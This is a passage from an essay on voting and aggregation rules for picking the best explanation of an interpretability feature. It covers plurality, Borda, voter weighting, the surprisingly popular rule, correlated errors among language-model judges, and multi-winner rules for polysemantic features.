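Ranked Pairs fails the same kind of test, for rankings as well as winners. No model with independent, equally reliable voters therefore makes either rule exactly optimal, but real voters don't fit such models, and both rules may still be accurate in practice. Conitzer and Sandholm show that without the independence requirement, every voting rule is optimal under some contrived model.

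Plurality and Borda have the statistical justification that instant-runoff and Ranked Pairs lack, but they mishandle duplicates, while the other two handle exact clones. Merging duplicates first removes much of this conflict. It is probably common for only two ideas to be left after merging. In that case, Grossi shows that a simple majority is the best estimate for any shared $p$ above one half, and all the ranked methods above give the same result.

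### Rankings from real people

Mao and colleagues tested the theory on simulated voters and then on real ones. The simulations had four candidates and ten voters, with 100,000 sets of ballots at each noise level. Some ballots came from Condorcet's model and others from the Thurstone model, in which each voter sees a candidate's true quality plus a normally distributed random error. Plurality was consistently the worst at picking the best candidate. Borda was the most accurate of the simple rules in almost every case.

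The real voters were Mechanical Turk workers, who earned ten cents for each ranking. They ranked sets of four pictures by number of dots and sets of four puzzles by number of moves needed to solve them, producing 3,200 rankings for each task. The pictures in a set might have 200, 203, 206 and 209 dots, and the puzzles might take 5, 8, 11 and 14 moves. Mao and colleagues drew random groups of ten voters and counted how often each rule picked the wrong top item. Procaccia and Shah later turned the same rankings into approval ballots.

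The results were nearly the opposite of those in the simulations. Borda was consistently among the rules with the most mistakes, and some of the differences were significant at the 1% level. Plurality was never the worst, and it did badly only at recovering the full order of the four items, where it made clearly more errors than Borda or Kemeny.

One likely reason is that the workers weren't equally reliable. Most compared the puzzles in their heads, but some used pencil and paper, a few built a physical puzzle, and a few wrote programs to find the exact answer. A mixture of experts and guessers can favor plurality by a wide margin. Suppose four of ten voters know the true order of four items and the other six rank them at random. Plurality elects the best item about 97% of the time, because the informed votes all go to it and the random votes are spread across all four. Borda elects it at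 most 81% of the time, because an informed ballot puts the best item only one point ahead of the second best, while a random ballot can put it three points behind.

This explanation works less well for the dots. Workers could do little except look at the pictures, and Mao and colleagues expected the workers to be similar in ability and effort. The researchers found the result for dots more surprising and didn't identify a cause.

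People who vote on explanations probably differ at least as much as the puzzle workers did. Some will read twenty texts and others will glance at two. This favors plurality, but the experiment did not test plurality's main weakness, which is that near-duplicates split the vote. The pictures' dot counts were all different and evenly spaced, so there were no near-duplicates. If two pictures had tied for the fewest dots, workers who noticed would have divided their first-place votes between them. Neither task included an answer that was true but too broad. The result therefore supports using plurality after a site has merged near-duplicate candidates, but it is little evidence of how plurality would perform on a raw list of explanations.

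Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2015), in *Voting Rules As Error-Correcting Codes*, used the same rankings to test a more cautious approach. They assume only that the ballots' average distance from the true ranking is at most $t$, without assuming a particular error model. Distance is usually the number of pairs in the wrong order. Several rankings may satisfy this condition, so their rule picks the ranking that minimizes the greatest distance to any of them, which guarantees an error of at most $2t$.

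This rule recovered the full order significantly better than 11 standard rules, including plurality, Borda, Kemeny and instant-runoff. In the main comparison, it used the ballots' true average error, which a site wouldn't know. It still did better than the other rules with a moderate overestimate of that error, but sometimes didn't with an underestimate. The experiment measured errors in the whole ranking, so it doesn't show that the rule is better at finding the top explanation.

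### Programs as voters

Researchers have also compared voting rules using machine-learning programs as the voters, since programs can cast any number of ballots. In *Voting with Random Classifiers (VORACE)* (Cornelio, Donini and colleagues, 2019), each voter was a classifier with randomly chosen settings, and it ranked the possible categories for an item. The average scores over 23 datasets, on a scale where 1 is perfect, were 0.9006 for plurality, 0.9002 for Kemeny and 0.8983 for Borda. The average individual classifier scored 0.8626, so voting under any of these rules improved the score by more than ten times the largest difference between them. Eleven of the datasets had only two categories, where these rules must all agree, but the differences would be tiny even if doubled to account for this.

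Language models show a larger gap. A common way to improve a model's answer is to ask the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, asked for a ranked list of possible answers each time and combined eight lists by instant-runoff, Borda or reciprocal rank. Reciprocal rank gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on. These are some of the average accuracies over six sets of questions, in percent:

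| Model | Plurality | Instant-runoff | Borda | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 60.1 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.0 | 71.3 | 70.7 | 71.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.4 | 76.3 | 76.2 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.9 | 87.4 | 87.1 | 87.3 |

The three ranked methods are within about one percentage point of each other, and all beat plurality. The gain almost disappears with GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model tested, so it may also be small for today's much stronger models. Wang and colleagues also tried approval voting, which did about as well as plurality.

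The comparison isn't quite fair to plurality, because its votes came from a different prompt that asked for one answer. Asking a model to rank several answers may change how it reasons. On one set of questions, the ranked methods already did better when each list had only one answer. Every rule is the same as plurality at that length, so some of the gain must have come from the prompt. On another set, the ranked methods did better only when lists had at least two answers, which is better evidence that the lower-ranked answers were useful.

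Ranked ballots also produced fewer ties. On a set of common-sense questions, plurality tied 5.1% of the time, instant-runoff 3.8% and reciprocal rank 2.3%. Fewer ties would help a site whose features get only a few votes each. But reciprocal rank shares Borda's weakness that the winner can depend on which explanation has a duplicate. In the cat election, it elects A when the duplicate is A′, but when the duplicate is B′ it elects B, by 14.5 points to 14.2.

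Changing how many points each position earns seems to matter little. *VisConf* (2026) ranks a model's attempts at questions about images by estimated quality, gives each attempt points for its position, and adds up the points for each answer. Four versions of Borda, some favoring the top positions much more than others, had average accuracies between 54.9% and 55.2%. According to the paper, ordinary Borda favors answers that appear often, so a correct answer supported by a few excellent attempts can lose. An explanation that only one careful contributor found could lose in the same way.

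The experiment closest to interpretability concerns attribution maps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier's decision. Different methods often produce conflicting maps. Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, treated ten methods as voters that rank patches of an image, and combined the rankings by Borda, Kemeny, Schulze and reciprocal rank fusion, a variant of reciprocal rank. To test a map, they covered its top patches and measured the classifier's performance. Lower performance means the map had found patches that mattered.

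On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best single method scored 0.34 with one of the classifiers, where lower is better. Every voting rule did worse when combining all ten methods, with scores from 0.35 to 0.39. Xu and colleagues then kept only top-ranked maps whose distances from the combined ranking fitted the error model behind the voting rules, which improved the scores to between 0.30 and 0.32. On a second measure, however, the filtered votes still did worse than the best single method.

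Filtering mattered more than the choice of rule, although the benefit may have come partly from removing poor maps, whether or not the rest fitted the error model. Xu and colleagues also trained separate classifiers on separate data to make the rankings more independent, but this made no meaningful difference. The result gives a site with explanations a reason to compare the winner of any vote with the candidate that has the best accuracy score, because a vote among mostly poor judges can be worse than the choice of one good judge.

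### Pooling judgments about a single explanation

Linguists face a related problem when several people label the same words or sentences and disagree. Qing, Endriss and colleagues (2014) tested alternatives to majority voting on new crowdsourced data in *Empirical Analysis of Aggregation Methods for Collective Annotation*. *Collective Annotation* (Endriss, 2017) sorts such alternatives into three families: those that correct for an annotator's habits, those that estimate an annotator's accuracy from agreement with the majority, and those that begin with the items on which people agree most.

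The correction for habits is the easiest to adapt. *Collective Annotation of Linguistic Resources* gives annotator $i$'s vote for category $X$ the weight

$$1 + \mathrm{Freq}(X) - \mathrm{Freq}_i(X)$$

where $\mathrm{Freq}(X)$ is how often everyone uses the category and $\mathrm{Freq}_i(X)$ is how often that annotator does. Explanations differ from feature to feature, so a voter can't have a habit of choosing "bananas". But a voter can have a habit of choosing "none of these fits". If someone does so on half of all features and the average voter does so on a fifth, each of those votes would have a weight of 0.7.

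Starting with the items people agree on is riskier, because near-unanimous agreement on one item casts doubt on anyone who dissents. That is sensible if the majority is right, but when the top examples are misleading, the dissenter may be the only person who looked at other texts. Statistical models of annotators are a more developed alternative. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues report in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* that these models have found correct labels more reliably than majority voting.

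The nearest test on feature explanations is Oikarinen and colleagues' crowdsourcing study of image neurons. Raters saw one explanation and a set of images and marked the images it described. The researchers combined the marks for each image in three ways, by averaging, by majority vote and with Bayes' rule, then correlated each result with the neuron's activations.

Bayes' rule starts from an estimate of how common the concept is. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 1% of images, the chance that it is really present is:

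| Marks for the image | Chance the concept is present |
|---|---|
| 1 yes out of 1 | 6% |
| 2 yes out of 2 | 31% |
| 3 yes out of 3 | 75% |

A majority vote would record the concept as present in every row. For a rare concept, most of those images could be false alarms, and an accurate explanation would get a poor score.

Bayes' rule with the same starting estimate for every image did only about as well as majority voting. When the researchers instead took the starting estimate from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase fits an image, Bayes' rule reached a similar error at about a fifth of the cost. The improvement therefore came mainly from adding SigLIP's estimates to the human votes, rather than from a better way of counting those votes.

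Oikarinen and colleagues then compared five methods of writing explanations on 100 neurons from each of two image models. Linear Explanations came first whichever starting estimate they used. For one image model, changing the estimate swapped second and third place, but those scores were close. SigLIP had also helped to produce the winning explanations and select the images, which may have given those explanations an advantage. Raters judged each neuron's five explanations separately and never voted between them, so the study can't show how plurality or Borda would have done.

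### What a direct test would take

No published study appears to have taken that last step. A study would need several serious candidate explanations for each feature, ballots from people who saw the same list, and a reliable way to tell which candidate is best. The explanations already on Neuronpedia wouldn't be enough. Of the 140 features Haldar and colleagues looked up, 27 had no explanation, and the same small Gemini model wrote the explanations for all the others.

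Voting rules could be tested on artificial features, whose correct explanations are known. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) created 80 features, each with a rule that made some scenes activate it strongly, others moderately and others not at all. It then paired each correct explanation with one that swapped the strong and moderate scenes. A scoring method that compared activation strengths ranked the correct explanation higher for all 80 features, while methods based on yes-or-no predictions did so for at most 22. Voters would also struggle to tell the two explanations apart if they saw only whether a text activated the feature. A test of voting rules would therefore have to show them the activation strengths. It should also include real features, since artificial ones may be tidier.

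Researchers would also have to merge near-duplicates without knowing which explanation was correct, or they could unintentionally favor it. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) groups a model's answers this way before a plurality vote. It also shows how to reuse votes. If a feature has 20 ballots, one can apply a rule to many random sets of three, five or ten of them to estimate how it would do on features with fewer votes. The paper points out that recording the number of correct votes isn't enough, because plurality's result also depends on whether the wrong votes agree with each other.

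The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose two rules choose different explanations for 10% of features, and on those features one rule is right 60% of the time and the other 40%. The test would need nearly 2,000 features to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. At ten ballots per feature, that is almost 20,000 ballots, about six times as many as Mao and colleagues collected for each task. Language models could cast them cheaply, but their mistakes may differ from people's.

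Without known answers, a site could still check whether a rule gives stable results. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) proposes choosing among voting rules by their consistency. For example, a site could randomly split a feature's ballots in half and see how often a rule elects the same explanation in both halves. This would expose a rule that depends too much on luck, but it can't detect a mistake that most voters or the rule would repeat. With thousands of voters like the 21 in the original cat election, plurality would elect "the word 'cat'" in both halves almost every time.

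## Giving reliable voters more weight

Most voters can be wrong about a feature while a few are right, for example when only the closest readers notice the color before "cat". In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, the MIT researcher Dražen Prelec points out that some evidence is widely known and some is concentrated in small groups. Ordinary vote counting favors widely known evidence, because every voter who relies on it adds a vote.

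A site can look for signs of who is well informed in voters' records on other features, their agreement with other voters, or their guesses about how everyone else will vote.

### Weights from a track record

Suppose a site knows the probability $p_i$ that each voter $i$ is right. A feature has two candidates, A and B, which seem equally likely before the vote, and the voters' mistakes are independent. If A is correct, each vote for A had probability $p_i$ and each vote for B had probability $1-p_i$. If B is correct, it is the other way around. The votes therefore favor A over B by the ratio

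$$\prod_{i \text{ chose A}} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \;\times \prod_{i \text{ chose B}} \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Each vote for A adds $\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$, and each vote for B subtracts the same amount for its voter. The best rule therefore gives each voter the weight

$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and elects the candidate with the larger total. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits this result to Nitzan and Paroush, who published it in 1982. Someone who is right half the time has a weight of zero.

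For example, a voter who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and a voter who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. If one 90% voter chooses A and three 60% voters choose B, A wins by 2.20 to 1.22, and the probability that A is correct is 73%. It would take six of the 60% voters to outweigh the 90% voter.

The result can change when there are more candidates, because several people are then less likely to choose the same wrong answer by chance. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that if mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers, the best weight with $K$ candidates is $\ln\frac{(K-1)p}{1-p}$. With three candidates, the 90% voter has a weight of 2.89 and the three 60% voters have 3.30 together, so the three win. But mistakes about features often aren't spread evenly. If everyone who overlooks the color chooses "the word 'cat'", the weights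 for two candidates are closer to the best ones, however many candidates there are.

A site can estimate $p_i$ by mixing in features whose best explanation it already knows from testing. Estimates from short records are unreliable. A voter who gets ten out of ten right would have an infinite weight, but adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure makes the estimate 11/12 and the weight 2.40. The effect of luck is harder to remove. A voter who is really right 60% of the time will get at least nine out of ten about 5% of the time, which gives them a weight of at least 1.61, about four times what it should be. The 500 or so votes in the Neuronpedia game's beta period were enough for at most about 50 players to cast ten each.

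### Learning error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They had patient records in mind, which contain mistakes that can't be checked against the truth. The method works as follows:

1. Guess the answer to each question, usually by majority vote.
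2. Compare each voter's answers with the guesses to estimate that voter's error rates.
3. Weight the votes by those error rates and recalculate the probability of each answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three people vote on 1,000 features with two candidates each. Anna is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time, all independently. On average, all three agree on 340 features, Anna is outvoted on 180, and Ben and Carl are each outvoted on 240. The method has only the votes to work with, and it produces these estimates:

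| Round | Anna | Ben and Carl (each) | Who wins when Anna disagrees with both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 76% | Ben and Carl |
| 2 | 78% | 70% | Ben and Carl |
| 6 | 77% | 64% | Anna |
| after many more | 90% | 60% | Anna |

Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". The first round underestimates the difference between the voters because it treats the majority as correct. But Ben and Carl also often disagree with each other, so their estimated reliability falls, and by the sixth round Anna's vote outweighs theirs combined. The final answers are right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a majority vote.

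The method depends heavily on voters making mistakes independently. If Carl had always copied Ben, the two would have formed the majority every time. The method would then have rated them both as perfect and Anna as right only 58% of the time.

The full method also can't be used on explanations without changes. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes the method as giving each voter an error table, with a row for each possible true answer and a column for each answer the voter might give. This works when every question has the same options, such as "benign" and "malignant", but explanations differ from feature to feature, so a site couldn't fill in the table.

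The simplest adaptation replaces the table with one accuracy figure per voter. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) finds that this version is easier to estimate and needs fewer questions. A site that has tested some features can calculate each voter's figure directly from those tests, which avoids starting from a majority vote that may be wrong.

A single reliability figure doesn't show what kind of mistake a voter makes. A site could also keep a small error table for contests between a broad explanation and a narrower version of it, since this choice recurs across features. Suppose a voter picks the broad explanation 95% of the time when it is right, but also 60% of the time when the narrower one is right. A vote for the narrower explanation then has a weight of $\ln(0.40/0.05) = 2.08$, and a vote for the broad one has a weight of $\ln(0.95/0.60) = 0.46$. With voters like this, one vote for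 "'cat' after a color" would outweigh four for "the word 'cat'".

### Surprisingly popular answers

A site may have no record of its voters. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a rule that needs only one question. Each person votes and also predicts how other people will vote. The winner is the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

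The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people answer yes, because they know it is a large, historic city. Those who answer no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% of people answer yes, but 90% would if Philadelphia were the capital. People who know these two percentages but aren't sure which situation they are in will predict that between 60% and 90% answer yes. The actual share, 60%, is lower than they predict, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

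The same could happen with an explanation. Suppose 20 people vote on the cat feature. Twelve choose "the word 'cat'" and expect 90% of voters to agree with them. The other eight choose "'cat' after a color", but they realize that the color is easy to miss and expect 75% to choose "the word 'cat'". The results are:

| Explanation | Average prediction | Actual vote |
|---|---|---|
| "the word 'cat'" | 84% | 60% |
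| "'cat' after a color" | 16% | 40% |

The color explanation wins, although it would lose under plurality.

Asking people how confident they are isn't a reliable way to tell who is right. Prelec and colleagues prove that even perfectly rational voters can produce the same votes and the same confidence levels on two questions with opposite answers. In their data, people who were wrong about whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania were about as confident as those who were right.

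They tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no items, which covered state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that answers would be split fairly evenly, so the rule had little chance to change the result.

The art study most resembles a choice between a safe answer and a more specific one. Most people guess that an unfamiliar artwork is cheap, because most artworks are. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

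Researchers have extended the rule to more than two options. In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021), people predict only the most common top choice or a single ranking, because predicting the share of votes for every possible order would be impractical. *SP-Rank* (2026) reports that this approach consistently improved the recovery of true rankings in geography, movies and paintings. Neither study used explanations, and recovering a whole ranking is a different task from finding the best candidate.

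The rule could therefore select a specific explanation over a more popular broad one, but only if some voters have noticed the detail and most people expect few others to choose it. It can't help if the top examples mislead everyone. It can also select a wrong explanation. Suppose "the word 'cat'" is correct, but 15% of voters see a pattern that isn't there and choose "cats in stories". If people predicted that only 5% would, the rule selects "cats in stories". People can roughly predict how many others will get a state capital wrong, but they have much less experience predicting votes about neurons.

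Small electorates make this worse. With five voters, one vote is 20% of the total, which is enough for an explanation to win if its average predicted share is 16%. A wrong explanation that each voter has a 10% chance of choosing would get at least one vote 41% of the time. The rule is better suited to a few disputed features with dozens of voters each than to a site's usual features. The site would also have to hide its vote counts, or people could copy them as their predictions. Allouche and colleagues also note that the extra question is itself a burden.

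### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

Dawid and Skene's method gives more weight to voters who agree with others. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to six methods that rank a model's neurons by how closely they relate to a given concept, such as a part of speech. This is the reverse of explanation, which starts with a neuron and looks for the concept.

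Researchers usually test a method for choosing neurons by training a classifier on the neurons it picks, but a classifier can learn the task from almost any neurons. In one of Fan and colleagues' tests, a classifier using 100 neurons chosen at random was 92% accurate, compared with 95% to 98% for neurons chosen by four of the methods. Since nobody knows which neurons are right, Fan and colleagues scored each method by its agreement with the others.

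One score, based on plurality, is the average overlap between a method's top neurons and those of each other method. The other, based on Borda, is a method's overlap with a single list that combines all the methods' rankings. On the Borda score, a method called Probeless came first with 0.53, the lowest of the six got 0.17, and a random choice of neurons got 0.02. Probeless simply compares a neuron's average activation on words that fit the concept with its average on other words.

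The gap between 0.53 and 0.02 shows that the methods find something in common, but not that they find the right neurons. Three of the six train the same kind of classifier and differ only in how they penalize large weights. Fan and colleagues warn that such methods could form a "lobby" that outvotes the rest. If three methods always picked the same wrong neurons and a fourth picked the right ones, each of the three would have an average overlap of 0.67 with the others, and the fourth would have zero. There is some evidence against a lobby here. One of the three similar methods agreed much less with the others, while Probeless, which works differently, agreed well with the remaining two.

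Agreement is most useful for finding outliers worth checking. If one candidate explanation differs from the rest, a site can test it on new texts.

### Language models as voters

Language models can vote on millions of features, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers measure this by the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between the errors of each pair of voters. A standard formula from survey sampling turns it into an effective number of votes:

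$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

If voters make independent mistakes, $\bar\rho$ is 0 and every vote counts in full. If they all make identical mistakes, $\bar\rho$ is 1 and the whole group is worth one vote. Between these extremes, the group is never worth more than $1/\bar\rho$ votes, no matter how many voters with the same average correlation are added.

Several papers report such measurements. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how one sentence relates to another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two chatbot answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online products, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts.

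| Voters | Number | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*: models with various prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint*: GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

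(The last figure comes from applying the formula to the paper's correlation.)

None of these models judged feature explanations, so the numbers could differ for that task. But the pattern holds across quite different tasks, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors.

People's errors are less alike than the models'. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same questions. That comparison somewhat favors people, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 annotators chose, so some of the models' shared mistakes may just be shared disagreements with people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* puts the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3.

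Shared mistakes make unanimous votes less trustworthy. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent voters with the same error rates would almost never all be wrong. On two of the three sets of questions, the best single model beat the majority vote by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, and on the third the two were about equal. In *SynthAVE*, however, a panel beat every individual judge.

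Weighting the models doesn't help much. Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's method and weights based on each model's known accuracy. At best, they closed 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved, and on one set of questions Dawid and Skene's method did worse than a plain majority. The surprisingly popular rule doesn't look promising either. Ai and colleagues replaced the predictions it normally uses with correlations between models' answers, and proved that in their setting the right answer's expected lead under this rule is no larger than under majority voting.

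Using different models may help more than using different prompts. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families. But Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the three most similar pairs of models all came from different companies.

A site shouldn't simply maximize the effective number of votes, which measures the votes' independence, not their accuracy. Hossain and colleagues' three leading models had only 1.4 effective votes, but their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Adding three Gemini models and five small open models raised the effective number to 3.8 but lowered the accuracy to 91.5%. When Hossain and colleagues changed the correct answers so that one group of models was often wrong together, the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0 even though the majority vote became less reliable.

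How well agreement predicts the right answer also depends on the format of the question. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between different models was an excellent guide in competition math, where wrong answers are scattered. Shared errors were most common on a multiple-choice test with ten options, because wrong models had few answers to choose from. A vote on a short list of explanations resembles the multiple-choice test, especially if the list includes a tempting broad explanation. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from polling models on questions of truthfulness, even with 25 times the compute of a single answer.

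These results matter most when people and models vote together. If nine models choose "the word 'cat'" and four people choose "'cat' after a color", a plain count is 9 to 4 for the broad explanation. But if the nine models are worth about two votes, as in Kohli's study, and the people's mistakes are mostly independent, the color explanation has more support. A site could measure this by having both groups vote on features it has already tested. Hossain and colleagues suggest using about 100 trusted examples to estimate accuracy and shared errors, and choosing the voting rule before applying it to new cases. When they used this approach on eight sets of fact-checking questions, it selected a plain majority every time.

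## Features with more than one meaning

Weighting voters by how often they agree with others assumes that each feature has one best explanation, so that if two voters choose differently, at least one must be wrong. But a polysemantic feature responds to several unrelated things, so both voters may be right. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives dice and poetry as an example, and contrasts this with a neuron that activates on knives, forks and spoons, for which "cutlery" would be a good single explanation. The paper calls the distinction subjective because nobody has formally defined what counts as a shared meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which also requires that changing the neuron's activation affects the model's behavior on both concepts. A site that asks only what a feature responds to can use the looser definition.

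Researchers use sparse autoencoders partly to separate such mixtures, but *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) reports that autoencoders with the best sparsity and reconstruction routinely learn features that mix concepts. A single layer can also contain both neurons with one meaning and neurons with several, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), so a site has to check each feature separately.

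### Voters who are all right

Suppose a feature activates equally strongly on 20 of 1,000 texts, 12 about dice and 8 about poetry. Of 20 voters, 12 notice the dice and 8 notice the poetry. The voters seem to disagree, though none of them has made a mistake. "Dice" wins, but it misses 40% of the activating texts. Its correlation with the feature's activations is 0.77, compared with 0.63 for "poetry" and 1.00 for "dice or poetry".

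More votes would only make "dice" look more certain. Dawid and Skene's method could also make the results for other features worse, because it would count the eight poetry voters as wrong and give them less weight on those features. The best-informed voters, who notice both meanings, may reject both explanations as incomplete.

### One compound explanation or several winners

An early player of the Neuronpedia game suggested separating a neuron's meanings with a vertical bar. Johnny Lin replied that the word "or" should work, as in "the letter c in a word or names of towns near Berlin", because the score would reflect both parts. He left open whether such a neuron should have one highly rated compound explanation or two highly rated separate ones.

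A compound explanation suits a site that displays one line and counts votes with a single-winner rule. Its accuracy score also covers the whole feature, whereas "poetry" gets a mediocre score even though it describes its part of the feature exactly.

Compounds get worse as the number of meanings grows. Lin expected compounds of four or five meanings to be unwieldy, and he expected people to submit the same parts in different orders. The number of possible orders rises from two for two parts to 120 for five, and votes could be split among these versions. A site can merge reordered compounds by comparing their predictions, but it can't merge "dice or poetry" with "dice or poetry or maps", because the second also predicts that the feature activates on maps. If maps appear in 20 texts that don't activate the feature, adding "maps" lowers the correlation from 1.00 to 0.70, which is below the correlation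 for "dice" alone. A voter who agrees with only two of the three parts has no way to indicate that.

With separate explanations, people can judge each part, and a contributor who noticed only the poetry can still help. But the site needs a ballot that accepts more than one choice and a rule for choosing a set of explanations. It could then join the winners with "or" and score the result as one compound explanation. Software can also search for good combinations. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) did this by joining simple concepts with "or", "and" and "not".

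### Choosing a set of explanations

The simplest way to choose two winners is to take the two explanations with the most approvals. Suppose the candidates are "dice", "words about dice" and "poetry". The 12 voters who noticed dice approve both dice wordings, and the other eight approve "poetry". The two dice wordings win with 12 approvals each, so the site shows the same meaning twice.

Lackner and Skowron (2020), in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, describe two rules that score whole sets instead. The approval version of the Chamberlin–Courant rule counts the voters who approve at least one explanation in the set. Proportional approval voting gives a voter who approves $x$ explanations in the set a score of

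$$1+\frac{1}{2}+\cdots+\frac{1}{x}$$

so each additional explanation adds less. Under either rule, the set with the highest total wins:

| Voters for dice and poetry | Set | Total approvals | Proportional score | Voters covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 8 | both dice wordings | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| 12 and 8 | one dice wording and "poetry" | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 14 and 6 | both dice wordings | 28 | 21 | 14 |
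| 14 and 6 | one dice wording and "poetry" | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Both rules return the two meanings when the voters split 12 to 8. When they split 14 to 6, proportional approval voting returns both wordings of the dice meaning and leaves out the other meaning. In general, if $s$ voters approve both wordings of one meaning and $r$ others approve a second meaning, proportional approval voting includes the second only if $r > s/2$. Chamberlin–Courant includes it if even one voter approves it.

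That makes Chamberlin–Courant sensitive to mistakes. In an example from Lackner and Skowron, 66 of 100 voters approve candidates a, b and c, 33 approve d, and one approves e. Suppose a, b and c are wordings of one meaning, d is a second meaning, and e is one person's mistake. If there are three winners, choosing the most approved candidates gives the three wordings. Proportional approval voting picks two wordings and d. Chamberlin–Courant picks one wording, d and the mistake.

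If the site merged duplicates first, three candidates would remain, with 66, 33 and 1 supporters, and it could then require a minimum level of support. But the site shouldn't merge "dice" with "dice in board games", because they make different predictions. The set-based rules remain useful for pairs like this, where one explanation is a narrower version of the other.

These rules can also miss a second meaning that everyone sees, because they depend on different voters noticing different meanings. If all 20 voters approve all three explanations, every pair ties under every rule in the table.

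They also come largely from work on representing people fairly. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014) proposed that every large enough group of voters with shared preferences should get at least one winner. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) applied related ideas to free text, condensing the opinions of 100 people into five statements. Such a summary should include widely held opinions even if they are incorrect, but a feature's page shouldn't include a wrong explanation just because many voters believe it. If misleading examples convince eight of the 20 voters of the same wrong explanation, Chamberlin–Courant will display it.

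*Evaluating approval-based multiwinner voting in terms of robustness to noise* finds that Chamberlin–Courant is the least robust of the rules it considers, and that taking the most approved candidates is much more robust. But its error models assume that ballots scatter around the whole correct set, which doesn't describe voters who each notice one meaning. *Robustness of Greedy Approval Rules* (2022) studies versions of both set-based rules that add one winner at a time, and finds that a minimal change in the votes can replace the entire winning set. A site should therefore check whether removing any single ballot changes what it displays.

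### How many explanations are correct

The rules above need to know how many winners to choose. In their 2022 paper, Allouche and colleagues estimate the number from the votes, within a minimum and a maximum. They use the voter weights described earlier, which depend on the probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$ that voter $i$ approves a correct and a wrong candidate. They prove that, if all approvals are independent, the most likely correct set consists of the candidates with the highest weighted approval totals. If each candidate is equally likely to be right or wrong before the vote, it belongs in the set when its total exceeds

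$$\tau = \sum_i \ln\frac{1-q_i}{1-p_i}$$

unless this would make the set too large or too small.

Suppose each of 20 voters approves 70% of correct candidates and 40% of wrong ones. An approval is then worth 1.25, as in the earlier example, and the threshold is 13.9, so a candidate needs 12 approvals. "Dice" just passes with 12, and "poetry" fails with eight. But careful voters who each notice one of two meanings would approve about 50% of correct candidates and perhaps 5% of wrong ones. Five approvals are then enough, and both meanings pass. The same ballots can therefore give one meaning or two, depending on how the site estimates voters' reliability.

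When nobody knows the voters' reliability, the method estimates it from the votes in repeated rounds, much as Dawid and Skene's does. Allouche and colleagues prove that this always settles after a finite number of rounds, though not necessarily on the best overall answer. They tested it on 76 people who looked at 15 football photographs and marked which of five teams they could see. The method was more accurate than both a majority vote on each team and picking the most common complete ballot. It did better still when it used the fact that each photograph showed players from one or two teams.

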